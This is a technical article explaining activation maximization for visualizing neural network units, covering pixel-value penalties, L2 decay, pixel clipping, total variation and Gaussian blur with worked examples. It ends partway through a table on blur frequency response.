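# Regularization and transformation robustness in activation maximization

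## Activation maximization and why it needs constraints

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. It starts from an arbitrary image, usually random noise, and changes the pixels step by step to make the chosen part respond more strongly. The final image represents the kind of input that part responds to most strongly. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience from the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a certain orientation.

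One could also search a collection of photographs for those that activate the network most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give several reasons for synthesizing an image instead. For example, if a photograph of a bird on a branch produces a strong response, we can't tell from that photograph alone whether the bird or the branch caused it. But synthesizing images without constraints mostly produces noise, and much of the research since 2009 has gone into constraints that steer the search towards readable images.

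### Networks, units and input gradients

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 on which much of this literature relies, takes a colour image as a grid of 227 × 227 pixels with three values per pixel, or about 155,000 numbers. It is a convolutional network, so its early layers consist of small grids of weights called filters. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products, then moves the filter by a fixed number of pixels (the stride) and repeats. The result is a map of responses, called a channel, with high values where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Each layer has many filters and produces many channels, which become the input to the next layer's filters. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero and pools, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

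After a few layers, each number summarizes a large part of the image. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 × 13 values. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) reports that each of these values depends on an area of the image 163 pixels wide, and that the areas for neighbouring values are centred 16 pixels apart. The last layers combine all positions and output 1,000 scores, one for each object class in ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

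A unit is the part of the network one wants to visualize, which can be a single value in a channel (one neuron), a whole channel, or one class score before the softmax. The function a(x) gives the unit's response to the image x. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* why the score before the softmax is a better target than the class probability. An optimizer can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of all the others, without making the image show that class. They also tried maximizing the probability and got poorer images.

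The input gradient, ∂a/∂x, is a list with one entry for every number in the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the response would change if that number rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. The network as a whole is strongly non-linear, but near any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient contains that function's weights. Large entries mark the pixels where the smallest change has the largest effect. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the layers. Training uses it to adjust the weights for given images; here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

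x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The researcher picks a small step size η by trial and error, then repeats the update until the response passes a threshold or stops growing, or until the allotted steps run out. Because a(x) may have many peaks, the procedure guarantees only a local maximum.

### The 2009 report

The name "activation maximization" and its formulation come from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a 2009 Université de Montréal technical report by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues. They wanted to see what units beyond the first layer compute, since those units' weights can't be viewed directly as a small picture the way first-layer weights can.

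One of their networks was a deep belief network, a stack of three layers in which each layer learns a probability model of the output of the layer below. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose layers learn to restore an input after random corruption. Neither was convolutional, and neither was trained to classify in the main experiments. The data were 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, generated by distorting MNIST digits, and 100,000 patches of natural images of 12 × 12 pixels.

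Erhan and colleagues searched for the image of a fixed norm (overall magnitude) that maximizes the unit's response. They started with an image of random values between 0 and 1, followed the gradient, and rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples after every step. They repeated this from nine random starts for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation.

Most of the nine runs gave roughly the same pattern, and the peak activations were close to one another. They had expected the runs to disagree, since the response of a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the image. The patterns also made some sense. Third-layer units in the digit networks responded most strongly to shapes like fragments or distortions of digits, and units in the natural-image networks to gratings and corners. They also presented each unit's pattern to the other units. The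 strongest response generally came from the unit the pattern was made for, so the patterns did not simply excite every unit.

The report also compares activation maximization with two other methods on second-layer units. Sampling from the belief network while holding one unit "on" produced images that looked like actual digits, whereas activation maximization produced pieces of digits. Erhan and colleagues thought the pieces might represent the unit more accurately, because the sampled images also reflect the other units involved. Adding up the first-layer filters, weighted by their connections to the unit, recovered only parts of what activation maximization found. They acknowledged that they had no objective measure for these comparisons and judged by eye.

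When the images were made modestly larger, to natural patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged to a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple to model. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, later objected that the technique needs careful initialization and gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that don't affect the unit's response. The nine runs that agreed on small images count against the first objection, but the failure on larger images is consistent with it. The second objection applies to any method that returns one image per unit.

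### What happens without constraints

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classifiers, with a penalty on large pixel values. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, repeated the procedure with minor changes to see how confident the classifier could become. They ran gradient ascent until the network assigned the target class a probability of 99.99%, and most of the resulting images were unrecognizable. Adding regularization made the images more recognizable and lowered the confidence slightly. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, describe such images as collections of "hacks": extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no global arrangement. The copies do raise the response; when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the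 repeated elements from images made by an evolutionary algorithm, the network's confidence in many cases fell a little. The problem persists in newer models. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) reports that the naive method produces high-frequency artifacts and lacks consistent global structure, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the classical remedies to the same noise when visualizing features of image-generating diffusion models.

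Researchers have proposed several causes of the noise. Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point to strided convolutions and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they do not fully understand the noise. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that a network may need larger weights on its high-frequency filters, which would make the gradient favour fine detail. The noise also closely resembles adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered by a tiny amount to make a network misclassify them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes the same resemblance in images optimized for whole directions in a layer rather than for single units.

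These images excite the unit, often more than any photograph would, so they are not optimizer errors. The argument for excluding them is that they differ from the images the network learned from. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a classifier divides up the space of all possible images, and that the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part real examples occupy. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that networks process natural images, so their behaviour on other images is of comparatively little interest. For security purposes, however, the unconstrained images are the relevant ones. Restricting the search is reasonable for understanding how a network handles photographs, as long as one remembers that the restriction also affects the resulting image.

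### Penalties, restrictions and update operators

A constraint can enter the procedure as a cost. One chooses a function R(x) that is large for undesirable images and looks for

x* = argmax (a(x) − R(x))

Simonyan and colleagues used the penalty form with R(x) = λ‖x‖², the sum of all squared pixel values multiplied by a constant λ that sets the penalty's strength. Each step then follows the gradient of the response minus the gradient of the penalty. This form is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes features with one penalty on squared pixel values and another on differences between neighbouring pixels, and also transforms the image at random before each step.

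Another approach is to forbid certain images outright. Erhan and colleagues allowed only images of one norm. One can also set a hard limit on pixel brightness, or confine the search to greyscale or low resolution. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) measured the effect of restricting resolution temporarily, using a network that predicts the responses of regions of the human brain. The target was a region selective for faces. When the search began at full resolution, the final image drove this region 3.59 times as strongly as the average of the others. When it began at 64 × 64 pixels and moved up through 128 to 256, the ratio was 13.33. The proposed explanation is that the search settles the overall layout before fine texture becomes available. The gain is large, but it comes from one region in one model.

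The remaining form leaves the objective alone and acts on the image. After each gradient step an update operator r replaces the image with a slightly more regular version of itself:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

The operator might blur the image, or shrink every pixel value by a small percentage. Yosinski and colleagues call this form "strictly more expressive" than a penalty. Any differentiable penalty R can be turned into an operator r that takes a small step, of size η, down the slope of R. For R(x) = λ‖x‖² the slope is 2λx, so the operator is r(x) = (1 − 2ηλ)x, which shrinks the image uniformly. But some operators don't correspond to any penalty. One of theirs estimates how much each pixel contributes to the unit's response and sets pixels whose contribution is below a chosen percentile to zero. A pixel just under the cut-off jumps to zero while one just above it keeps its value, and no smooth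 penalty has a slope with such a jump. When no R corresponds to the operator, the final image no longer solves a stated maximization problem.

In practice, the penalty and operator forms overlap. Mahendran and Vedaldi write their brightness limit as a penalty that is infinite outside the permitted range, but their algorithm enforces it with an operator that moves the image back into range after each step. Random shifts and rotations fit the scheme less neatly because they change the image on which the network computes a(x), not the penalty on the image.

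### What "prior" means

Researchers often call these constraints priors, a word from probability theory. Suppose p(x) is the probability of meeting the image x in the world, and p(y|x) the probability that a classifier gives to class y when shown x. The probability of image and class together is the product p(x)p(y|x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

log p(y|x) + log p(x)

and maximizing this has the same shape as maximizing a(x) − R(x), with R(x) in the place of −log p(x). An improbable image is a costly one. Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, used this reading to bring the different versions of activation maximization into one framework, and the 2019 survey works it out case by case. Using no constraint amounts to a uniform prior, under which television static is as likely as a photograph of a dog. The penalty λ‖x‖² corresponds to p(x) proportional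 to exp(−λ‖x‖²), a Gaussian distribution centred on the average image.

The response being maximized corresponds only loosely to log p(y|x). For a class output, log p(y|x) equals the class's score minus a term that grows with the scores of all the classes, and maximizing the raw score drops that term. The survey notes that the image may then excite a related class just as much. For example, an image made for the hartebeest, an antelope, may also activate the unit for the impala.

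The Gaussian prior is a poor description of photographs. It treats every pixel value as independent of the others, so an image drawn at random from it would be coloured static. It serves only to penalize extreme values. Smoothness terms do relate a pixel to its neighbours, but according to the survey, hand-designed priors match at most the local statistics of natural images, and none of them specifies that a bell pepper is one object rather than six scattered pieces. Yosinski and colleagues found coherent structure spanning more than 100 pixels in some of their beetle images. Their simple local regularizers could hardly have supplied this structure, so they credited it to the classifier.

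Mahendran and Vedaldi provide the clearest evidence that these regularization terms are not probability densities fitted to natural images. Their smoothness penalty raises the differences between neighbouring pixels to a power β, and values of β below 1 match the statistics of real photographs better than larger ones. But when they reconstructed images from a network's activations, the standard setting β = 1 produced isolated spikes, and lower values make the spikes worse. They chose β = 2, which models natural images less well but gave cleaner, though blurrier, pictures.

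## Limits on pixel values

The simplest regularizers limit how large pixel values can get, regardless of their position in the image. The classifiers in this literature subtract the average training image from their input, so x holds deviations from that average. An image of zeros is the average image, and a pixel with a large value, positive or negative, has a colour far from the average.

### Why the scale needs a limit

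Suppose every value in x doubles. A convolution computes weighted sums, so its output doubles as well. Setting negative values to zero and pooling both preserve the doubling. Each layer also adds constants called biases, but if one ignores them, then

a(cx) = c·a(x)

for any positive number c. Any image with a positive response then gets a higher one through more contrast alone. The maximization has no solution, and the final image depends on when the researcher stops the run.

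AlexNet contains normalization layers, which divide each value by a measure of how large the surrounding values are. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that with such layers, rescaling the image has no effect on the output. Low-contrast and high-contrast versions of the same picture then score equally well, so only a bound on pixel values can determine the scale. They consider the bound even more important in networks without normalization layers, where the response grows with the range of the image. One network they visualized, the deep classifier VGG-VD-16, has no such layers.

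The biases do matter in the first few layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) observed in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* that training tunes these biases to the usual range of pixel values. Keeping x in the range of real photographs therefore also keeps the inputs to these layers in the range they were trained on.

### A unit with two pixels

A linear unit that depends on only two pixels illustrates how a limit affects the image. Let a = w·x with w = (3, 4), so a = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so without a constraint, each update with step size η adds η(3, 4) to the image, and both pixel values keep increasing until the run ends.

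Now the norm ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂²) must be at most 1. The response equals ‖w‖‖x‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and x, so it is highest when x points in the same direction as w and has norm 1. Since ‖w‖ = 5, the solution is x = w/5 = (0.6, 0.8), with a response of 5.

With a penalty instead of a bound, the quantity to maximize is

3x₁ + 4x₂ − λ(x₁² + x₂²)

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 3 = 2λx₁ and 4 = 2λx₂, or x = w/(2λ). For λ = 0.5 the solution is (3, 4), with a response of 25 and a penalty of 12.5. For λ = 2.5 it is (0.6, 0.8), the same as under the bound. The ratio of the two values is 3 to 4 in every case. The constraint affects only the scale, so the solutions would look identical if stretched to fill a screen's brightness range.

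The same holds for any unit with a(cx) = c·a(x), linear or not. Write x = su, where u is a pattern of norm 1 and s is its scale. The objective becomes s·a(u) − λs², which is highest at s = a(u)/(2λ). At that scale, the objective equals a(u)²/(4λ), so the pattern u with the highest response is best for any λ. In such a network, a stronger L2 penalty (a penalty on the sum of squared values) can't make the best pattern look more natural. In practice, λ can affect the pattern somewhat, because real networks have biases and normalization layers, and because a run may stop before it reaches the maximum.

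Erhan and colleagues used such a bound. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) fixed the norm at 1 when testing whether a unit in a network trained without labels had become a face detector. It used projected gradient descent with line search, which tries out step lengths and returns the image to the permitted norm after each step. The resulting image showed a face, and so did the 48 test images with the strongest responses. Because the top test images may reflect noise, while the optimization may end in a poor local optimum, agreement between the two checks is better evidence than either alone.

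### The first ImageNet class images

Simonyan and colleagues believed they were the first to apply activation maximization to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They maximized the pre-softmax class score minus the penalty λ‖x‖². Their network resembled AlexNet but had fewer filters per layer, and they trained it on 1.2 million labelled images. For 17.7% of the validation images, the correct class was not among the five classes it scored highest. Because the training images were labelled, they already knew which class each output represented. With an unsupervised network, researchers first need a separate set of labelled images to find the unit that responds to a concept such as faces.

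They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. The penalty has no slope at zero, so the first step follows the class gradient alone. The method gives one picture per class because the starting image is fixed, unlike the random starts of the 2009 report.

The images contain recognizable parts of the objects they represent. Nguyen and colleagues, who studied them for their work on fooling classifiers, list dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and note that features such as the ears recur across the image. Simonyan and colleagues remark that a single image captures several aspects of a class's appearance, and Yosinski and colleagues later called the images "slightly discernible". All of these judgements were made by eye. The 2013 paper doesn't report the value of λ or the network's confidence in the images, and it doesn't compare them with images made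 without the penalty, so it can't show how much the penalty contributed.

The paper's comparison of targets is also less conclusive than it looks. Simonyan and colleagues blamed their poor results with the softmax probability on its dependence on the other classes' scores. In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest another cause. The gradient of the probability s_i of class i is

s_i (∂a_i/∂x − Σ_j s_j ∂a_j/∂x)

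where the sum runs over all classes. The factor s_i in front is tiny at the start, around 0.001 if the network divides its probability evenly among 1,000 classes. The search then hardly moves, and a penalty suited to the raw score can easily outweigh the gradient. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor s_i and keeps the other classes' scores in the formula. The survey reports that this version works well. If the other classes' scores were the real problem, it should have failed too.

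Nguyen and colleagues reported the missing confidence figures in their replication, which maximized the softmax probability starting from the average image plus a very small amount of noise. With an L2 constraint, confidence averaged 98.591%, compared with more than 99.99% without regularization. The constraint therefore lowered confidence only slightly, leaving it far above the same network's median of 60.3% on 50,000 real validation photographs.

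### L2 decay

Nguyen and colleagues did not subtract a penalty from the objective in that experiment. They used the update-operator form, called L2 decay, which multiplies the whole image by 1 − θ at every step. The fraction θ was 0.01 in their case. To see what decay does over a whole run, suppose the gradient has the same value g at every step, as it does for a linear unit. One full update is then x ← (1 − θ)(x + ηg). The image stops changing when the update returns the image it started with:

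x = (1 − θ)(x + ηg)

θx = (1 − θ)ηg

x = ((1 − θ)/θ) ηg

At this resting point, decay removes as much in each step as the gradient adds. The image is again a multiple of g, so decay also sets the image's scale without changing its pattern.

Yosinski and colleagues used values of θ as far apart as 0.3 and 0.0001. The resting point is 2.33ηg for θ = 0.3, little more than two gradient steps from the average image, and 9,999ηg for θ = 0.0001, over 4,000 times as far. Each update shrinks the remaining distance by the fraction θ, so the image covers half the distance in about two steps with θ = 0.3 but takes about 6,900 with θ = 0.0001. At the smaller value, a run of a few hundred steps ends long before decay has much effect. After 500 steps from zero, the image is at 488ηg, compared with 500ηg without decay.

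These numbers help explain why the optimization failed when Yosinski and colleagues applied decay alone and too strongly. An image that must stay within a few steps of the average has little room to build up a pattern, and in a non-linear unit the gradient may have to change many times along the way. Yosinski and colleagues kept four combinations of settings from a random search. The one behind most of their published images used θ = 0.0001 and also blurred the image regularly. Two others had no decay. The fourth, with θ = 0.3, had no blurring and tended to give high-frequency patterns, as one would expect if decay controls only scale.

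The resting point also depends on the step size η. If decay comes from a penalty λ‖x‖², then θ = 2ηλ, and for small steps the resting point is close to g/(2λ) regardless of η. But if a researcher fixes θ and halves η, the resting image becomes half as large. Nguyen and colleagues lowered the step size without changing the decay, which gave the regularization far more weight. Many classes then never reached 99% confidence, though some of the images were clearer. They had also increased the blurring slightly, so the improvement can't be attributed to decay alone. Comparing decay strengths therefore requires both θ and η.

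### Steeper penalties and a ceiling

An L2 penalty shrinks every pixel in proportion to its value, so it also weakens the moderate contrasts found in real photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted to limit extreme values while leaving ordinary ones mostly unchanged. In their 2014 work on feature inversion (reconstructing an image from the activations it produced), their penalty raised each absolute pixel value to the power α = 6 and summed the results separately for each colour channel.

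Mahendran and Vedaldi revised the term in 2016. Let r be the length of a pixel's colour vector, r = √(red² + green² + blue²), with the three colours again measured from the average. For an image of H × W pixels the penalty is

N_α(x) = (1/(HW·B^α)) Σ r^α

where the sum runs over all pixels and B is the typical value of r, which they set to 80. An image in which every pixel has the typical length costs exactly 1.

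The revision makes the term isotropic in colour, so its value depends on how far a pixel is from the average but not on the direction. The 2014 version lacked this property. It gave a penalty of B⁶ to a pixel that deviated by B in the red channel only. A deviation of the same length spread equally across all three channels is B/√3 in each, so its penalty was 3(B/√3)⁶ = B⁶/9. The old term thus penalized the red deviation nine times as heavily as the grey one, and its designers acknowledged that it might slightly bias the colours.

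The pull on a pixel is the derivative of its penalty. For α = 6, this derivative is proportional to r⁵, so the pull is 1/32 as strong at r = B/2 as at B, and 32 times as strong at 2B. For an L2 penalty, the factors are 1/2 and 2. The α = 6 penalty is therefore nearly flat over the ordinary range of pixel values and rises steeply beyond it.

Mahendran and Vedaldi added a hard ceiling at twice the typical length, so no pixel may exceed r = 160. When they used the ceiling without the soft term, pixels tended to saturate, meaning they ended up at the limit. The same happens with the two-pixel unit if the only rule is that neither value may exceed 1 in size. Nothing opposes the gradient below the ceiling, so both pixels rise until they reach it. The solution is (1, 1), and the ratio of 3 to 4 is lost. A pixel with a weight of 0.01 would also rise to 1.

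The soft term reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With a penalty of λ(x₁⁶ + x₂⁶), each pixel settles where 6λx⁵ equals its weight, so its value is proportional to the fifth root of the weight. For weights of 3 and 4, the values are in the ratio 1 to 1.06. A pixel whose weight is 100 times smaller than another's gets a value only about 2.5 times smaller, whereas under an L2 penalty it would be 100 times smaller. An image made with α = 6 can therefore show parts that barely affect the unit almost as vividly as the parts that affect it most. This calculation assumes a linear unit, an image that has converged, and no other regularizer, so the size of the effect will differ in a real network.

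### Setting unneeded pixels to zero

None of these limits leaves any part of the image blank. Every pixel in the unit's receptive field generally has some gradient, however small, so every pixel shifts towards some pattern that slightly raises the response. Yosinski and colleagues wanted images that show only the main object, so they designed two update operators that set the remaining pixels to exactly zero.

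One method clips pixels with a small norm by computing the length of each pixel's colour vector and setting all pixels below a chosen percentile to zero. At a setting of 50, each application sets the dimmer half of the pixels to zero. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier used the same operation at the 20th percentile, together with decay and blurring, and found that it tended to make the images slightly sparser.

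The other operator clips pixels with a small contribution to the response. The direct way to measure a contribution is to set the pixel to zero, run the network again and record how much the response changes. For a 227 × 227 image that means 51,529 runs for a single update. Yosinski and colleagues approximated the change with the gradient instead. If the network is close to linear around x, removing pixel j changes the response by about

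|Σ_c x_jc · ∂a/∂x_jc|

where c runs over the three colours. This product of pixel and gradient takes one backward pass for the whole image. The absolute value protects pixels that matter in either direction. One could also delete the pixels whose removal would raise the response, but gradient ascent already pushes those the right way, and deleting them could carry the image out of the region where the linear approximation holds.

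The two operators can delete pixels in a different order. If one greyscale pixel has a value of 10 and a gradient of 0.1, and another has a value of 2 and a gradient of 3, their contributions are 1 and 6. Norm clipping would start by deleting the second pixel, which has the smaller value, while contribution clipping would start with the first, which contributes less. For a linear unit under an L2 penalty, the two operators would agree, because each pixel's value is then proportional to its weight and the brightest pixels also contribute the most.

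Yosinski and colleagues increased the strength of each operator separately and found that both make images harder to interpret when they are too strong. A likely reason is that a percentile removes a fixed share of the pixels, even if some of them are needed. At the 90th percentile, which one of their combinations used for contribution clipping, only about 5,150 pixels survive each application. A deleted pixel can return only if the gradient steps before the next application raise it past pixels that have been growing for many steps, so the pixels kept early tend to remain. Norm clipping favors pixels that were bright early on, even if activating the unit turns out to require others. Contribution clipping favors pixels whose effect is large at the current image, so a part of the object that would matter only once the rest was in place may never form.

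The blank areas don't show that the unit ignores the background, because the operator would have blanked the same share of pixels for a unit that responds to the whole scene.

### Shuffled pixels

A greyscale image whose left half has the value 1 and whose right half has the value −1 contains the same pixels as a fine checkerboard of those values, in a different order. The two images therefore have the same sum of squares and the same sum of sixth powers, and they pass or fail any ceiling together. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph into static would also leave these quantities unchanged. Norm clipping has the same limitation, since it ranks pixels by brightness regardless of position. Contribution clipping depends on position, but only through the gradient, so any preference for one arrangement over another comes from the network.

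Because the L2 penalty has no information about shapes, readers can rule it out as the source of the dog faces and fox ears in the 2013 images, but it also gives no protection against fine noise that stays within the permitted range. If the checkerboard excites a unit slightly more than the two plain halves do, the checkerboard scores higher at every value of λ, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from both. Only a regularizer that compares pixels with their neighbours can reverse that order.

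## Smoothness: total variation, blurring and edge-preserving filters

Total variation (TV) adds up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels over the whole image. The total is small for an image made of a few flat areas and large for static. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced TV as a penalty for feature inversion in November 2014 and later used it for activation maximization. In December 2014, Nguyen and colleagues described a closely related way to get smooth images, which is to blur the image slightly after every gradient step.

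### The TV penalty and its exponent

Let x_ij be the pixel in row i and column j of a greyscale image. The penalty is

TV_β(x) = Σ ((x_i,j+1 − x_ij)² + (x_i+1,j − x_ij)²)^(β/2)

Each term combines a pixel's differences from the pixels to its right and below it into a single length, then raises that length to the power β. For colour images, each of the three channels contributes its own sum. Standard total variation has β = 1.

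A 100 × 100 image split into two plain halves with values 1 and −1 has a single jump of 2 in each row, so its TV penalty at β = 1 is 200. A checkerboard of the same values has a TV penalty of about 28,000, which is about 140 times as large, although the L2 penalty is the same for both images.

The exponent determines how the penalty treats edges. Along a single row of pixels, the penalty is the sum of |x_j+1 − x_j|^β. Suppose the brightness has to rise by 1 from left to right. It can do so in one step, or in four steps of 0.25 each:

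| β | One step of 1 | Four steps of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

Splitting a sharp edge into n equal steps multiplies its penalty by n^(1−β). At β = 1 a sharp edge and a gradual ramp have the same penalty, so which one appears depends on the unit's response. At β = 2 a four-step ramp has a quarter of the sharp edge's penalty, and a ten-step ramp has a tenth. A sharp edge then survives only if it raises the response by more than the extra penalty. Otherwise the optimization spreads it out, and the image looks blurred.

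The 2016 version of the penalty also divides by the number of pixels and by V^β, where V is the typical length of the difference between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi set V to B/6.5, or about 12.3 for their typical pixel length of B = 80. An edge where one channel jumps by 80 between neighbouring pixels is 6.5 times as large as a typical difference, so its penalty is 6.5 times as large at β = 1 and 42 times as large at β = 2.

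At β = 2, the penalty's derivative with respect to a pixel x with four neighbours is 2(4x − the sum of the neighbours), or 8 times the difference between x and the neighbours' average. A small gradient descent step on the penalty therefore moves every pixel part of the way towards the average of its neighbours, which blurs the image slightly. Yosinski and colleagues likewise describe the penalty as similar in effect to blurring.

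At β = 1, by contrast, the pull in a single row has the same strength however large the difference is, because the slope of |d| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. It therefore removes small fluctuations completely but takes only a fixed amount off a large jump. This is why standard total variation produces images made of flat patches with sharp borders.

The name "total variation" is therefore a little misleading for the β = 2 term. The 2014 paper uses it, but Mahendran and Vedaldi correct this in a footnote to their 2016 paper, which says that the term is a quadratic norm at β = 2. The description "edge-preserving" applies only at β = 1, so readers need the exponent to know whether a published image could have shown sharp edges.

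### Spikes at β = 1

Standard total variation keeps edges, but Mahendran and Vedaldi avoided it because it left isolated spikes in their reconstructions. Their 2014 paper shows an example in an image reconstructed from features of a network's first normalization layer. Such spikes are a known problem in image interpolation, which fills in an image between a limited number of sample points. Strides and pooling create a similar situation because they make a network's activations depend strongly on the image at some points and much less on the points between them.

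They explain that, along a line between two sample points, total variation depends only on how much the brightness changes overall, so a sudden change adds no more to it than a gradual one. In two dimensions, it also depends on the length of the boundary where the change happens. A disc of radius r that is brighter than its surroundings by 1 has a total variation of 2πr, the length of its outline. If the network's response requires only a bright centre, the smallest disc, a single pixel, has the lowest total variation.

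A higher exponent helps because it favours spreading an isolated spike into the surrounding pixels. Take one pixel of value 1 on a background of zeros. At β = 1 the penalty is 3.41, and raising the pixel's four neighbours to 0.25 increases it to 4.70, which favours keeping the spike narrow. At β = 2 the same change lowers the penalty from 4 to 3.

The same reasoning applies to exponents below 1, which fit photographs better but make the spikes worse. An exponent of 0.5 penalizes sudden changes less than gradual ones, even along a line. Raising β to 1.5 removed the spikes but added some blur, as β = 2 did. Mahendran and Vedaldi described the β = 2 image as "washed out".

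The papers demonstrated the spikes with feature inversion, where the optimization has to match every activation in a layer. Activation maximization constrains the image less because it maximizes only one unit's response, and the papers do not show how bad the spikes would be in that case. Later work used an edge-preserving form of total variation for activation maximization, with good results.

### Total variation as a separate step

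That later work is by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, a paper mainly about units that respond to several different kinds of image. They took total variation out of the objective and turned it into an update operator. Each iteration first moves the image x along the gradient of the unit's response. It then replaces x with a smoother image z that stays close to x. One can write this second step as finding the z that minimizes

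TV(z) + (λ/2)‖z − x‖²

with β = 1. A large λ keeps z close to x, so the result is sharp, and a small λ allows more smoothing. This λ therefore works in the opposite direction to the λ of a penalty.

To see what the step removes, consider a single row of pixels with a bar w pixels wide and of height h on a flat background. Lowering the bar by δ saves 2δ in total variation, because the bar has two edges, and costs (λ/2)wδ² in distance from x. The best choice is

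δ = 2/(λw)

For λ = 2, a bar one pixel wide loses 1 unit of height, and a bar 20 pixels wide loses 0.05. A bar disappears if its height is less than the amount it would lose. The step therefore removes narrow, faint detail and leaves wide areas almost untouched, with their edges as sharp as before. A Gaussian blur would soften the edges of both bars.

This minimization is awkward for ordinary gradient descent because |d| has a kink at zero, where most differences in a smooth image should end up. Nguyen and colleagues used split Bregman, an algorithm for convex problems with such kinks. It introduces a second set of variables for the differences between neighbours, then alternates between two easy problems. Finding the image with the differences fixed is a quadratic problem without kinks. With the image fixed, the algorithm moves each difference toward zero by a set amount, stopping at zero.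 If that amount is 0.1, a difference of 1 becomes 0.9 and one of 0.05 becomes 0. A running correction term forces the separate differences to agree with those in the actual image. Nguyen and colleagues ran 100 of these iterations for every gradient step.

Some update operators have no corresponding penalty, but this one does. Suppose the image has stopped changing, so that the smoothing step exactly undoes the gradient step ηg. At the minimum of the expression above, the slope of TV must equal λ times the distance the step moved the image, or ληg. The gradient of the response is then 1/(λη) times the slope of TV, which is also the condition for a maximum of

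a(x) − (1/(λη)) TV(x)

So if both methods converge and use β = 1, they optimize for the same kind of image. They differ in the path the image takes during optimization and in how accurately they handle the kink.

Nguyen and colleagues found the separate step more flexible than Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty and thought the results slightly better, but they didn't publish a controlled comparison. The two methods differ in exponent as well as algorithm, and by the argument above, the exponent is more likely to explain any difference in the final images.

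### Gaussian blur as an update operator

The earliest use of image blurring listed in *Feature Visualization*'s history of regularizers is in the appendix to "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled". Nguyen and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur of radius 0.3 after every gradient step to steer the search away from high frequencies. In the same runs, they clipped the dimmest pixels and used L2 decay of 0.001, compared with 0.01 for the images they made with decay alone.

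A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose width, σ, sets how far the averaging reaches. If σ is 0.3 pixels and the curve is sampled at whole pixels, the nearest neighbour gets less than 0.4% of the central pixel's weight. A single application would be invisible, so the effect comes from applying the blur repeatedly.

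Yosinski and colleagues included blurring among their four operators, with settings for its width and the number of steps between blurs. They set an interval because blurring takes more computation than the other operators. Three of their four chosen combinations use blurring, always at every fourth step. The width is 1.0 in the combination behind most of their published images and 0.5 in the other two that use blurring.

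A wider blur applied less often can replace a narrower blur applied more often, because the squared widths of successive blurs add. Blurring with width σ₁ and then with width σ₂ has the same effect as one blur of width √(σ₁² + σ₂²), so n blurs of width σ equal one blur of width σ√n. For example, four blurs of width 0.5 equal one blur of width 1, so blurring at width 1 every fourth step smooths the existing image about as much as blurring at width 0.5 every step.

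A 400-step run that blurs the image every four steps applies 100 blurs. If each has width 1, their combined effect on detail added at the very beginning is equivalent to a single blur 10 pixels wide. The final image is much sharper than that because gradient updates keep restoring whatever the unit responds to, so the result reflects a balance between these updates and the blurring.

### What blurring does at each frequency

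The Fourier transform makes it possible to calculate this balance. It writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency ω, a direction and an amplitude. If one measures ω in radians per pixel, a wave repeats every 2π/ω pixels. The highest frequency along a row is ω = π, where the brightness alternates from one pixel to the next. Blurring doesn't mix the waves with each other. It multiplies the amplitude of each by the factor

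T = exp(−σ²ω²/2)

which is close to 1 for broad waves and close to 0 for fine ones.

Let X be the amplitude of one wave in the image and G its amplitude in the gradient, and suppose that G stays constant during the run. A gradient step followed by a blur gives X ← T(X + ηG). This is the update for L2 decay with T in place of 1 − θ, so the wave stops growing at

X = (T/(1 − T)) ηG

The factor T/(1 − T) is the resting gain, which gives the amplitude a wave finally reaches as a multiple of what one gradient step adds. Under L2 decay the gain is the same for every wave, but with a blur it depends strongly on frequency. For σ = 1 the values are:

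| Frequency ω | Wave repeats every | Left after one blur (T) | Resting gain T/(1 − T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/8 | 16 pixels | 0.926 | 12.5 |
| π/4 | 8 pixels | 0.735 | 2.77 |
| π/2 | 4 pixels | 0.291 | 0.411 |
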